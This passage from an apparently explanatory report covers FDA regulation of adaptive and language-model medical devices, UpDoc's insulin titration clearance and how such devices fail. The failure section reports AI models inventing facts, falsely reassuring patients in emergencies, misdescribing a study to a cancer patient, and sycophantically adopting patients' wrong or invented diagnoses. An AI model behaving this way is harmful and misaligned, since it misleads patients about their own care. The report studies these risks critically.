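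An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a "defined learning process" with two stages. In the first stage, the algorithm learns, for instance from new cases added to its training data. In the second, the update, the new version goes into use, and the same input may then produce a different output. By this definition, BrainSense is not adaptive. The Pennsylvania detector went through the learning stage, but no updated version was used with a patient.

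The AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 2019 were typically locked. The agency described locked and continuously learning algorithms as two ends of a spectrum. Its examples of adaptation included adjusting to a hospital's local patients or to one physician's preferences. A device that becomes slightly different for every patient is harder to evaluate because each version has data from only one person.

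In 2023 the FDA followed the discussion paper with draft guidance on planned changes. According to the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, the guidance covers both changes that software makes automatically and changes that people make by hand. This shifted attention from the type of algorithm to the individual change and how it happens, which suits a device with several parts.

Generative AI has since made "locked" harder to apply. FDA observed in 2024 that such products may give different outputs for the same input and may rely on models that their owners expect to change often. A language model whose output is partly random fails the "same result" test even if nobody changes it. In the 2026 discussion paper, the agency doubts that methods developed for "software with bounded inputs and fixed outputs" will suit these devices, as RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*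 reports. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, from the law firm Katten, also notes that generative devices may keep adjusting after release in response to local data and user interactions.

### Frozen weights and a growing memory

Memory adaptation is difficult to classify because a device's responses can change while its code and weights stay the same. Suppose a patient tells an epilepsy app in March that an arm is shaking, and the language model advises calling the clinic. Over the next three months, the app saves several notes, each recording that the shaking turned out to be a harmless tremor. In June, the patient sends exactly the same message and gets a reassuring reply about tremor.

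This differs from random variation. When a model picks its words at random from unchanging probabilities, a tester can run the same question a thousand times and measure how often the answer is wrong. The saved notes change those probabilities, so an error rate measured in March may no longer be accurate in June.

This device could reasonably be called locked. Its input in June was the message plus the notes, and the same input would have produced the same range of replies in March. BrainSense also needs information about the recent past, and few people would say its rule changes. An engineer can read the notes, replay an old conversation with the memory as it stood that day, or delete the memory to restore the original behaviour. A bad weight update is much harder to inspect because its effects are spread over many parameters.

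The case against calling the device locked rests on the second half of the 2019 definition, "does not change with use". From the patient's side, the device has clearly changed. Saving a note and supplying it with later messages also closely resembles the two stages of adaptation, learning and then updating, except that no one checks the new version in between. Language models can learn a new task from a few examples in their prompt, so memory can have some of the same effects as retraining. And if notes count as input, almost any learning system could be called locked, since its weights are also stored data and could be counted as input too.

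The practical difference is how much the memory can hold. A maker can test BrainSense across its whole range of currents. If an app's memory consists of three fields with five, four and two possible values, a maker can also test all 40 combinations. But if 30 different notes can each be present or absent, there are 2³⁰ possible memories, or more than a billion, even ignoring differences in wording. A small structured memory therefore behaves much like settings, and it seems fair to treat a device that uses one as locked. A device whose language model writes its own notes in free text is better treated as adaptive, even though the model's weights are frozen.

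The FDA has not settled the question, but its 2026 paper suggests the same answer. Innolitics reports that the agency would evaluate the finished device "as configured and intended to be deployed", not the foundation model on its own. A device that will have a memory in use would then need to be tested with one. The proposed tests include long conversations, in which a model may gradually stray outside its permitted role. Notes that accumulate over months could have the same effect more slowly. Makers can also limit what a memory can affect. UpDoc's insulin software, for instance, uses a fixed rule to set the dose.

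## A cleared device that keeps the dosing rule fixed: UpDoc

People with type 2 diabetes who start insulin often need several changes of dose. Too little insulin leaves their blood glucose high, and too much can push it dangerously low (hypoglycaemia). Clinicians therefore start cautiously and adjust the dose in steps (titration). Sharif Vakili, a primary care physician and UpDoc's chief executive, says in Healthcare Innovation's *Is Chronic Care Management Ready for Clinical AI Agents?* that a patient may wait three months for the appointment where the dose is next adjusted. UpDoc's software adjusts it between appointments. Patients report their readings by talking or typing, and the app replies with the dose that their clinician's rule produces.

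### How UpDoc sets a dose

FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes three components: a web portal for clinicians, a phone app for patients and a cloud application. In the portal, clinicians choose the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target and the rule for changing the dose. They also decide how the app responds to high or low readings and to symptoms.

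The cloud application contains a Conversation Service, also called the UpDoc Agent, and a Clinical Service. The names suggest that the Conversation Service collects the patient's data and the Clinical Service calculates the dose. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) interprets the design the same way.

The company's summary, which FDA (2025) published with the clearance letter, gives the limits on dose changes. By default, one adjustment can raise or lower the dose by at most 20%. Increases come every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin. Decreases can happen daily, but repeated decreases prompt a clinician review. If a patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells them to seek medical attention.

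UpDoc is therefore a locked algorithm with personalised settings. Its dosing rule is also *deterministic*, meaning that chance plays no part in it. The FDA authorised a change control plan with the device, though the decision summary mentions six categories of change and lists only five. Every change under the plan must keep the dosing rule deterministic, and data imported from a new source must match manually entered values exactly. Neither document gives a figure for how accurately the app must record what a patient says.

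### Clearance as a dose calculator

The FDA gave UpDoc 510(k) clearance on 23 December 2025. Its predicate was d-Nav, an insulin calculator from Hygieia that the FDA had cleared in February 2019.

| | d-Nav | UpDoc |
|---|---|---|
| How patients enter glucose readings | Keypad or linked meter | Keypad, chat, voice or linked meter |
| Example of a target range | 80–130 mg/dL | 80–130 mg/dL |
| Usual limit on one change | 20%, or 30% for increases in some plans | 20%, unless the clinician sets another |
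| Dose increases | At most weekly | Every 3 to 10 days |
| Symptoms | Not an input | Can change the dose or lock the app |

According to Innolitics' *d-Nav System*, Hygieia's own predicate was My Insulin Doser, which could run on a Palm Pilot. The FDA regulates these calculators under a rule written for software that predicts normal lung function. Innolitics notes that the rule is sparse. Unlike the rule for seizure monitors, it doesn't pair specific hazards with specific tests, and it wasn't written for conversational software.

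The company says in its summary that it did no clinical testing, and the FDA decision summary marks clinical studies "Not applicable". The FDA relied on software documentation (including a risk analysis and test results), cybersecurity information, and usability studies. It held the software documentation to the standard for a "major level of concern" because wrong dosing advice could harm patients.

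The usability studies included clinicians and patients with varying experience of technology and diabetes. The FDA concluded that these users could carry out the critical tasks safely. Its summary doesn't give the number of participants or how often the app misunderstood them.

d-Nav's clearance summary had no clinical trial data either, although a trial existed. Muoio, in *Hygieia's cloud-based insulin titration app wins 510(k) clearance*, reports that *The Lancet* published a randomised study with 181 patients in the same month. However, Hygieia's service also employed a small team of health professionals, so the trial was not a test of a calculator working alone.

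Clearing a rule-based calculator without a new trial is defensible if the rule follows established guidelines, since software tests can check the arithmetic thoroughly. But UpDoc's main new feature compared with d-Nav is that patients can talk to it. How well it understands them depends on their accents, their phones and background noise, and only tests with real speech could measure that.

### Does the cleared device contain a language model?

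The FDA's two documents don't mention language models or any other artificial intelligence. They refer to voice and chat interfaces and to the UpDoc Agent, which a developer could build without a language model.

The claim that the product uses a large language model comes from the company. In June 2026, UpDoc (2026) announced FDA clearance for the first medical software with "patient-facing large language models" and initial deployments at Cleveland Clinic, Allegheny Health Network and UCSF Health. It also described a platform that facilitates lab orders and coordinates care, which goes well beyond the insulin instructions the FDA cleared.

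At the time, Innolitics could not tell whether the announcement referred to the December clearance or a newer one. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* treats it as the December clearance. Innolitics notes that, according to press reports in 2024, UpDoc used several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's MedLM. The FDA's public record does not identify any model, version or prompt.

This helps to explain an apparent contradiction in the press. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, had told it that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of them enabled by generative AI. Yet the same article quotes Vakili and describes UpDoc as a company that uses agentic AI. The Congressional Research Service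 had also found no authorised generative AI device, but it published that finding two weeks before UpDoc's announcement.

The most likely explanation is that the FDA is describing the dose calculator it cleared, while UpDoc is describing the whole product. The FDA may regard the conversation as just another way of entering data.

The FDA's published list of AI devices could easily miss UpDoc too, because the agency compiles it mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries. The FDA warns that the list is not comprehensive and plans to explore ways to tag devices that contain language models. It is also possible that the version reviewed in 2025 did not contain a language model, or that the spokesperson was mistaken.

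Until the FDA or UpDoc clarifies this, the clearance is good evidence that the FDA accepts a conversational interface around a fixed dosing rule, but it gives little reason to think the agency has evaluated a language model.

### The Stanford trial

UpDoc says in its announcement that its platform follows a "landmark clinical trial" led by its founders at Stanford. *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) reports the trial's results. The researchers randomly assigned 39 adults with type 2 diabetes to voice-guided titration or usual care. The results cover eight weeks of follow-up for the 32 who completed enrolment. All of them needed to start or adjust a once-daily dose of basal insulin, which provides a steady background level.

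In the voice group, clinicians chose a titration protocol for each patient. Patients then spent about two minutes a day telling an Amazon smart speaker their latest glucose reading and insulin use, and the speaker told them what dose to take. In the other group, clinicians adjusted doses as usual and patients kept an online log. Everyone knew which group they were in.

| | Voice-guided | Usual care |
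|---|---|---|
| Patients | 16 | 16 |
| Median time to the optimal dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Patients with controlled glucose at eight weeks | 13 (81%) | 4 (25%) |
| Average number of dose adjustments | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Average change in fasting glucose | −45.9 mg/dL | +23.0 mg/dL |
| Insulin adherence, from patients' logs | 82.9% | 50.2% |
| Episodes of non-severe hypoglycaemia | 11 | 10 |
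| Episodes of severe hypoglycaemia | 0 | 0 |

These differences are large, but the trial was small, and the 56-point gap in glucose control has a 95% confidence interval from 21 to 91 points. The usual-care group also got worse during the trial, which Nayak and colleagues acknowledge could exaggerate the benefit. The absence of severe hypoglycaemia among 16 patients is encouraging but weak evidence of safety. Even if the true risk over eight weeks were 17%, a group of 16 would have about a one in twenty chance of seeing no cases.

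The voice group probably did better because its doses changed more often. Vakili told Healthcare Innovation that the result was "not particularly mysterious", since those patients received about five times as many adjustments. The trial had no group that used the same rule through a keypad, so it can't show whether talking to the software added any benefit.

The trial also tested different software, which Vakili describes as a research system that "wasn't UpDoc at that time". DHInsights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026) reports that he and his colleagues founded the company three months after the trial ended. The research system ran on Amazon's Alexa and was "rules based and deterministic". Enrolment finished a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The trial therefore supports frequent adjustments within limits set by a clinician, but provides no evidence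 about how accurately a language model records what patients say.

### Does a fixed dosing rule make the device safe?

Steptoe attributes the clearance to UpDoc "keeping the model away from the decisions". DHInsights reports a law firm's view that separating the conversation from the dosing engine makes a product easier to validate.

In this design, if the language model invents a plausible dose, it has no effect on the calculation. Engineers can test the rule on thousands of combinations of readings and settings, and clinicians can read the rule before they prescribe it. None of this is possible to the same degree when a language model chooses the dose itself.

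But the rule calculates the dose from the recorded reading, which may differ from the one on the patient's meter. Innolitics therefore considers the main risk to be that the language model extracts the wrong facts or sends them to the wrong place.

Suppose a patient takes 20 units of insulin a day and has a target fasting glucose range of 80 to 130 mg/dL. In this invented plan, the software averages three fasting readings, adds 2 units if the average is above 130, and leaves the dose alone if it is within the range. On the third morning, the meter shows 180. The patient says "one-eighty", but the Conversation Service records "one-eighteen".

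| | Three readings (mg/dL) | Average | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the meter | 128, 136, 180 | 148 | Increase to 22 units |
| In the software | 128, 136, 118 | 127 | Stay at 20 units |

The rule has worked exactly as designed and given the wrong instruction. Every test of the dosing logic would still pass.

The harm in this case is probably modest, because the patient's glucose stays too high only until the next adjustment. The reverse error is more worrying, because a patient whose glucose is already on target gets more insulin. For example, if the true readings are 128, 122 and 118, their average is about 123 and the dose should stay the same. If the software records the last reading as 180, the average becomes 143 and the dose goes up.

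Even a low error rate adds up with daily use. If the software misrecorded one reading in 200 at random, a patient who reported every day would have an 84% chance of at least one error in a year. Averaging would prevent some of those errors from changing the dose, but far from all.

Several controls could help:

- **Read-back.** The app repeats the number and asks the patient to confirm it. Showing "118" on the screen is safer than saying it aloud, because the patient may mishear it just as the software did. The app should also take the number from the database. A language model that repeats it from the conversation could say 180 while the database holds 118.
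- **Range checks.** A check for impossible values would miss this error, since 118 is an ordinary reading. A comparison with recent readings could do worse. The previous two averaged 132, so the software would have more reason to query the correct 180 than the incorrect 118.
- **Direct meter data.** If the meter sends its reading to the app, nobody has to say it aloud. UpDoc can connect to a Bluetooth meter or a continuous glucose monitor, but patients can also report readings by voice. Where the app has both, it could compare them.
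- **Dose caps.** These can't correct a mistaken instruction to keep the same dose. In the reverse case, the unnecessary increase is 10%, well within UpDoc's default cap of 20%. A cap on each step also leaves room for repeated errors, since three increases of 20% would take the dose from 20 units to about 35. The clinician's maximum dose would have to stop the rest.

UpDoc's symptom lock might catch the consequences of an error, for instance if the patient reports feeling shaky, but the Conversation Service would also have to record that symptom correctly. Vakili told Healthcare Innovation that physicians still double-check the system, but a physician who looked only at the log would see a reading of 118 and a sensible decision to leave the dose unchanged. To catch the mistake, the physician would need the meter's own record or a recording of the conversation.

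The FDA's documents describe the meter connection, the dose limits and the symptom lock. They don't describe read-back, although UpDoc may well use it, and Innolitics includes confirmations in its reconstruction of the design.

UpDoc is best compared with other methods of data entry by how often each records the wrong number, because patients can also mistype a reading on d-Nav's keypad or copy it wrongly into a paper diary. Speaking may also help people who find apps difficult. A study could measure UpDoc's error rate by checking spoken readings against the meter's memory, and could also check that the dose the patient hears is the one the rule calculated. UpDoc's public FDA documents contain no such figures, and the Stanford trial relied on patients' own reports, so a misheard reading would have gone into its results unnoticed.

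## How these devices can fail

A misheard glucose reading can lead UpDoc's dosing rule to the wrong dose even though the rule itself is correct. A device that learns from its patients can go wrong in more places, from the language model and the training to the phone that delivers the alarm:

| Where it starts | Failure | Strongest evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Invented facts | A reported case involving a general chatbot |
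| Language model | False reassurance | Tests on written cases |
| Language model | Giving in to a mistaken patient, or changing the answer with the wording | Simulated conversations |
| Language model | Drifting outside the intended use | A reported case involving a general chatbot |
| Learning | Wrong patient labels | Measured in patients |
| Learning | Lower sensitivity after training on wrong labels | Predicted |
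| Learning | Overfitting and loss of earlier skills | Predicted for these devices |
| Learning | Feedback loops | Predicted |
| Use | Alarm fatigue | Observed with existing monitors |
| Use | People who stop checking | Little direct evidence |
| Phone or app | Alarms that never arrive | Recalls and safety warnings |

### Invented facts and false reassurance

A language model can write a plausible sentence whether or not it has the facts. For example, an epilepsy patient's electrodes might come loose at 2 a.m., and in the morning the patient asks the app how the night went. The database shows no seizures after 2 a.m. because nothing was recorded after that. If the model replies that the night was quiet, it has made up what happened in those hours, and the patient has no reason to doubt the answer. The FDA considers authentic-looking hallucinations a significant challenge wherever accuracy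 is critical.

False medical claims from a chatbot may have contributed to a death. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues report that an AI convinced Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia, that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's recommended treatment would make it worse. The AI inaccurately described a study it cited. Riley's son Ben obtained opinions from two doctors who had written the study, and both contradicted the AI, but Riley kept refusing treatment until it was too late. In *The role of AI in the death of my father*, Ben Riley writes that there was no evidence of the complication and that AI "likely hastened his declining health". This is a relative's judgement, and the illness was serious regardless. The Star's *He warned about the dangers of AI* (2026) reports that Joe Riley had accounts with many AI tools, none of them a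 medical device prescribed for his cancer.

A language model can falsely reassure patients who need urgent care. Researchers at Mount Sinai wrote 60 patient scenarios and gave them to ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the work as the first independent safety evaluation of the tool. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* reports that the tool recommended less urgent care than patients needed in 52% of the emergencies. For example, it told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to get evaluated within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. It did well on textbook emergencies such as stroke, though.

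Digital Health Insights (2026) reports that, in a case of early respiratory failure, OpenAI's tool described the danger in its explanation and then advised the patient to wait. The way a language model writes does not guarantee that its advice will follow from its reasoning. The tool also sent about 65% of non-urgent cases to a doctor, so making it more cautious would not solve the problem. The researchers tested the tool in early 2026, and OpenAI may have improved it since.

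### Giving in to a mistaken patient

Language models tend to agree with their users even when the users are wrong, which researchers call *sycophancy*. To measure it, Manoranjan and colleagues gave nine models 1,391 medical cases. Each model read a case and ranked five possible diagnoses. A simulated patient then insisted on a different diagnosis three times without mentioning any new symptoms. On average, the models moved the patient's wrong diagnosis to the top of the list in 23.2% of conversations. The figure rose to 32.1% when the wrong diagnosis was a close alternative to the right one.

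Some patients in the experiment claimed to have a disease that didn't exist, with a name such as "Vorliera syndrome". Results varied widely between models:

| Model | Changed its leading diagnosis when the patient suggested a close alternative | Adopted an invented disease |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.5% | 2.8% |
| MedGemma-27B | 48.3% | 26.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 79.2% | 50.0% |

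MedGemma is a version of Gemma with further medical training, so the difference between the two suggests that such training helps.

When patients expressed only mild doubt, without naming another disease, the leading diagnosis changed in 65.0% of conversations. This seems especially relevant to a seizure monitor, where the usual objection is probably something like "I don't think that was a seizure". Some of the changes may have replaced a wrong first diagnosis, because the models already did poorly on the harder cases. The effect is clearer in the exam-style cases, where accuracy fell by 11.3 to 31.9 percentage points, depending on the model, when patients argued for a close alternative.

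*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) found much lower rates. Its 1.2 million trials tested five open-weight models on 500 medical questions, with one false claim per question. When a user challenged a correct answer, the models gave in 6.99% of the time. Users challenged the model only once, and the questions came from public health websites, which probably explains much of the difference. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of a particular device's error rate, which depends heavily on the questions and on how hard the patient pushes.

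Models also gave in more often to users who said they were physicians (9.01%) than to laypeople (5.05%). Citing several invented sources raised the rate at which models accepted a false claim in the user's first message from 1.99% to 3.08%, but lowered it from 8.69% to 5.67% when the claim challenged an earlier answer. The models seem to have examined the sources more closely after giving an answer.

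Giving a model the right information does not reliably prevent this. Ping and colleagues put the verified answer in the models' instructions in half the trials. The models gave in to 6.30% of challenges when they had the answer and 7.80% when they did not. An epilepsy agent with access to an accurate seizure record could therefore still agree with a patient who disputes it. In the Pennsylvania system, patients labelled seizures by choosing yes, no or uncertain, so a language model that gave in during a chat would not directly change the training data.

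### Conversations that drift outside the intended use

Each reply from a language model depends on the conversation so far. If the model has already answered a few personal questions, it may be more likely to answer another, even one that has little to do with the device. A filter that checks one message at a time can miss this gradual change.

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a woman named Rottenberg used ChatGPT as a therapist called Harry for months before her death. The conversation ran to nearly 1,800 pages, and her human therapist did not know that she was suicidal. Nobody markets or regulates ChatGPT as a mental health treatment, so this was not a medical device failure, but a patient can confide in a device's chat function in the same way.

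The Pennsylvania app asked patients about depressed mood and anxiety three times a day. If the scores changed markedly, the language model could write up to three personal follow-up questions. Goldblum and colleagues describe a scope check only for questions about data, not for the general chat that made up most of the patients' messages. They found no unsafe messages, but a few days of use is unlikely to reveal a slow drift.

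A device's makers can also widen its role deliberately. In the preprint's imagined exchange, the implant tells Dave, the veteran, that he might consider taking 0.5 mg of Ativan, a sedative, if his seizure risk passes 80%. Medication advice like this needs different evidence from an alarm.

A maker may fix all of these problems and see some return after an unannounced update to the foundation model.

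### When a patient's wrong answer becomes a training label

People with epilepsy often don't know they have had a seizure, because it may happen during sleep, cause no noticeable symptoms, or leave them with no memory of it. *Monitoring Antiseizure Medication Change Using Ultra Long‐Term Electroencephalogram* covers more than 9,000 seizures recorded by electrodes under the skin, about twice as many as patients and carers wrote in their diaries. In *Feasibility and signal quality of the Minder® implantable continuous EEG monitoring® system*, 14 of 26 seizures had no diary entry.

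Some people record their seizures much more accurately than others. In *Real‐world epilepsy monitoring with ultra‐long‐term subcutaneous electroencephalography*, one participant's diary matched the recordings perfectly, while another participant reported some seizures and missed others. *Early detection of antiseizure medication inefficacy using an implantable continuous EEG system* describes a woman who recorded 1,169 (37%) of the 3,122 seizures her implant detected.

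An invented patient who confirms three of eight seizures would be about as accurate as she was. Say that this patient spends four days on the ward, and that the app asks about everything the detector flags. The detector catches six seizures and misses two, which the patient doesn't notice either. Of the six it catches, the patient confirms three, denies two because of amnesia and ignores the question about one. The Pennsylvania rule would label them as follows:

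| What happened | Seizures | Training label | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector caught it, patient confirmed it | 3 | Seizure | Yes |
| Detector caught it, patient denied it | 2 | Normal | No |
| Detector caught it, patient did not answer | 1 | Left out | No label |
| Detector missed it, patient did not report it | 2 | Normal | No |

Four of the seven seizures are labeled as normal brain activity in the training data, but the labels would still score very high on simple accuracy. Four days of EEG contain about 43,000 of the scalp detector's ten-second windows, which start every eight seconds. If each seizure lasts a minute and overlaps about nine windows, only about 35 windows, or less than 0.1%, have the wrong label.

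The two denied seizures would probably do more damage than the two missed ones. The Pennsylvania program trains more often on windows where the detector's output differs from the label, so that the detector learns from its mistakes. The program would count a denied seizure as a false alarm and train on it repeatedly. For a missed seizure, the detector's output and the label both indicate that nothing happened, so training mostly reinforces an error the detector already makes.

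Now suppose the detector also raised 40 false alarms over the four days, and the patient correctly rejected most of them. Retraining teaches the detector to ignore EEG that resembles the rejected events. This removes 30 of the false alarms, but the detector also stops responding to the kinds of seizure that the patient denied. If the next four days brought the same mix of events, the two versions would compare like this:

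| | Original detector | Retrained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Seizures caught | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| False alarms | 40 | 10 |
| Sensitivity | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Precision | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| F1 score | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Seizures caught, counting only those the patient confirms | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

False alarms fall by 75% and the F1 score rises by 64%, but the detector now misses half the seizures. Someone who checked the detector against the patient's own answers would see no loss, so detecting the problem requires an independent reading of the EEG.

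The Pennsylvania team had such a reading, and sensitivity held steady, which is evidence against a large and consistent fall. But with a median of two seizures per patient, the study could easily have missed a smaller fall. If retraining made detectors miss one in five of the seizures they used to catch, a patient with two such seizures would still have a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) of having both caught. In a group of 13 such patients, the median change in sensitivity would be zero about 85% of the time.

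Patients can also report seizures that did not happen. During video monitoring, the woman with the implant reported four events that showed no sign of a seizure on the video or EEG. In the Pennsylvania study, about half of a typical patient's button presses matched no seizure. Training on these wrong labels could make a detector raise more false alarms, although false alarms fell overall in that study.

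### Overfitting and forgetting

A detector *overfits* when it learns patterns in its training data that do not hold elsewhere. Data from a few days in hospital may be unrepresentative because epilepsy units often reduce patients' medication to bring on seizures. Goldblum and colleagues found that as medication fell, activity across the brain became more synchronised. A detector that adapts to this pattern on the ward may perform worse when the patient goes home on a full dose.

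Developers usually check for overfitting by holding back some of the data, as the Pennsylvania program does with the most recent 15%. The invented patient's three confirmed seizures cover about 26 windows, which leaves about four for the check. All four would come from the end of the third seizure, and the detector would already have trained on the beginning of that seizure, so passing the check would be little evidence that it can detect the next one.

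For scalp EEG, the program also adds a copy of each recording with the left and right channels swapped, which makes the detector less likely to memorise one side. It stops training early if results on the held-back data stop improving, but this safeguard relies on the same few windows.

Further training can also make a detector lose abilities it already had. The woman with the implant mostly had focal seizures, which begin in one part of the brain. She also reported five possible convulsive seizures that no one saw and she could not remember. Under the Pennsylvania rule, "uncertain" answers don't become labels, so a detector retrained on her answers might get hundreds of examples of her more common seizures and none of the more dangerous convulsive kind. It could gradually become worse at recognising the seizures for which she most needs an alarm.

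The Pennsylvania team thinks its precautions against forgetting may also explain why sensitivity did not improve. A developer who wants a detector to learn new kinds of seizure has to allow larger changes, which increases the risk of forgetting. Overfitting and forgetting are well-known problems in neural networks, but nobody yet knows how often they would affect people who use these detectors at home.

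### Feedback loops

An alert can change what a patient does, and the patient's behaviour then changes the data the device learns from. Dave's implant, for example, predicts seizures. Suppose one pattern of brain activity leads to a seizure 80% of the time. The device warns Dave whenever the pattern appears, and he takes his tablet, which reduces the risk to 20%. After ten warnings, he has had about two seizures instead of eight.

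If the device learns only from outcomes, it will rate the pattern as fairly harmless and stop warning Dave. He will then stop taking the tablet, and his seizure risk will go back up to 80%. The device might eventually resume the warnings, but only after Dave has had more seizures for it to learn from.

Recording when Dave takes a tablet would help, because the software could analyse treated and untreated occasions separately. But if he follows every warning, there are no untreated occasions to learn from. Someone would have to withhold warnings occasionally, which is hard to justify when the likely result is a seizure. The maker could instead use data from before the warnings began, though those data would become less relevant as Dave's condition changed.

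A warning can also produce false evidence that it was right. A patient who has just read that a seizure is likely may watch closely for twitches and report one as a seizure. That report would then increase the device's confidence in a mistaken prediction.

The Pennsylvania detector recognises seizures that have already started, so its feedback loop would arise from the app's questions instead. Once the app stops asking about the two kinds of seizure that the invented patient denied, it no longer prompts a relative who sees one to correct the record. Each round of retraining then labels these seizures as normal again.

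These loops are still predictions, since the Pennsylvania team tested its retrained detectors only on recordings.

### Alarm fatigue and missing checks

When most alarms are false, people start to ignore them. This *alarm fatigue* can undo the benefit of a sensitive detector. Published false alarm rates for seizure monitors vary widely. The two EpiWatch figures below come from the American Academy of Neurology (2026), and the EpiMonitor result comes from *Real-World Performance of an FDA-Cleared Seizure Detector* (Chen, Bistoni and colleagues, 2025).

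| Monitor | Setting | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| EpiWatch | Hospital | 0.08 |
| Other devices, in the EpiWatch comparison | Not stated | 0.67 to 2.52 |
| EpiMonitor wristband | Daily life | 0.24 |
| Pennsylvania detector before retraining and the phone's filter | Hospital | About 14 |

Even a low rate of false alarms can mean that most alarms are false. The study by Chen and colleagues, which the wristband's maker funded, followed 35 people for a total of 2,491 days. The device detected 103 of 107 convulsive seizures, but it also gave 0.24 false alarms a day, or about 600 in total, so only about 15% of its alarms were real. *The future of epilepsy care in the United Kingdom* gives the same percentage for an earlier wristband by that company and lists brushing teeth, cycling and preparing food among the causes of false alarms.

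Some families stop using these monitors. *Sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP)* surveyed families of children with epilepsy, and about a third of respondents said they had monitoring equipment that they were not using. False alarms were the most common specific reason, at 28%. *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit* cites a survey in which about a quarter of parents admitted that they didn't respond when glucose monitor alarms went off repeatedly.

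False alarms can lead even professionals to ignore a device. *Implementing the IMPALA continuous monitoring system for paediatric critical care in Malawi* reports that nurses in the study ignored monitors because they could not tell real alarms from false ones. Some changed the thresholds or turned the alarms off.

Reducing false alarms therefore improves safety, and might justify a small loss of sensitivity. If a detector catches 83% of seizures but a tired carer responds to only 75% of its alarms, the patient gets help for about 62% of seizures. If a detector catches 75% and the carer responds to 95% of its alarms, the patient gets help for about 71%. These response rates are invented, and nobody has measured how much retraining would change them. *Temporal Divergence of True and False Alarms in Pediatric Nocturnal Seizure Monitoring* reports that, in 65 children, 30% of one monitor's false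 alarms came between 6 and 9 a.m., so a different threshold for the early morning might help without retraining.

When a device raises no alarms, people may assume it is working and stop checking it. Clinicians may also stop reviewing a system after months without an obvious mistake. This is plausible, but there is less direct evidence for it than for alarm fatigue. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* cites a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI assistance than without it, which suggests that pairing an expert with an AI does not guarantee a better result. Warnings may not help much. Manoranjan and colleagues cite an experiment in which labels about sycophancy changed how people saw an AI but not how much it influenced them.

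### Alarms that never arrive

The best-documented failures involve ordinary software. The FDA (2025) warned people with diabetes that their phones might not deliver safety alerts, or might play them too quietly. Users of glucose monitors, insulin pumps and other devices had reported these problems. The causes included "do not disturb" settings, new wireless earphones and updates to the phone's operating system. The FDA advised patients to turn off automatic system updates and check their alert settings at least once a month.

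Errors in the app itself can have the same effect. The FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitor Apps Correction* describes a design error in Dexcom's G7 and ONE+ apps. If the sensor's transmitter failed, the app stopped reporting glucose values without sounding an alert. The FDA put the correction in its most serious recall category, although Dexcom had received no reports of injuries. Another FDA recall record describes a defect in one Android version of the older G6 app that could close the app unexpectedly and stop all alarms. The FDA (2026) also recorded a recall of Medtronic's MiniMed Go app, which failed to give certain night-time alerts under one combination of settings.

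A device that learns from patients would be vulnerable to the same faults, which could also affect its training. The Pennsylvania program leaves unanswered alerts out of the training data, so a silenced phone would only reduce the number of labels it receives. If a program counted unanswered alerts as "no seizure", a patient who turned on "do not disturb" would train the detector to ignore real seizures.

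Official incident records give little idea of how often seizure monitors fail. FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* database lists only four adverse event reports from 2021 to 2026 for monitors that use signals other than brain waves, including one about a defective alarm. Yet the 35 people in the EpiMonitor study had about 600 false alarms between them. Families have little reason to report each false alarm to a regulator, and they may never find out that a monitor missed a seizure at night.

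## Letting software choose stimulation settings

When software picks a bad stimulation setting, the current reaches the brain before anyone can judge the setting, and the first sign of the error may be slurred speech or a stumble. A false alarm from a seizure monitor is easier to catch because someone can look at the patient and see that nothing is wrong.

Learning which settings work is also riskier than retraining a detector. The Pennsylvania team could test its retrained detectors on old recordings, because a new detector can analyse the same EEG. But a recording of a patient walking at 3 milliamps doesn't show how they would have walked at 4, so the software has to try 4 milliamps on the patient to find out.

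Besides the choice of electrode contact, deep brain stimulation has three main settings: amplitude (the strength of each pulse), frequency (the number of pulses per second) and pulse width (how long each pulse lasts). *Semi-automated approaches to optimize deep brain stimulation parameters in Parkinson's disease* (Louie, Petrucci and colleagues, 2021) estimates that there are millions of possible combinations and that tuning can take 50 hours or more. Clinicians already choose settings by trial and error, but they watch the patient as they do so.

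### The planned Parkinson's trial

Goldblum and colleagues want to replace some of the monthly programming visits that follow surgery. Their platform would combine a conversation about how the patient feels with an algorithm that searches through settings. In their example, the device asks whether the patient's walking is adequately treated, then adjusts the settings while the patient goes for a walk. Movement sensors could add precision. If this works, it could help patients who live far from the few specialists who program these implants.

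The trial does not seem to have started. The preprint described it as in preparation, and in mid-October 2026 *AI platform lets patients communicate with their medical devices* reported that the team was still preparing the studies with Lauren Hammer, a Penn neurologist. Both descriptions are brief, and neither specifies how far the software could change the settings. Testing settings during a walk is a natural way to see how they affect walking, but a bad setting is also most likely to cause a fall then.

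### How an automated search works

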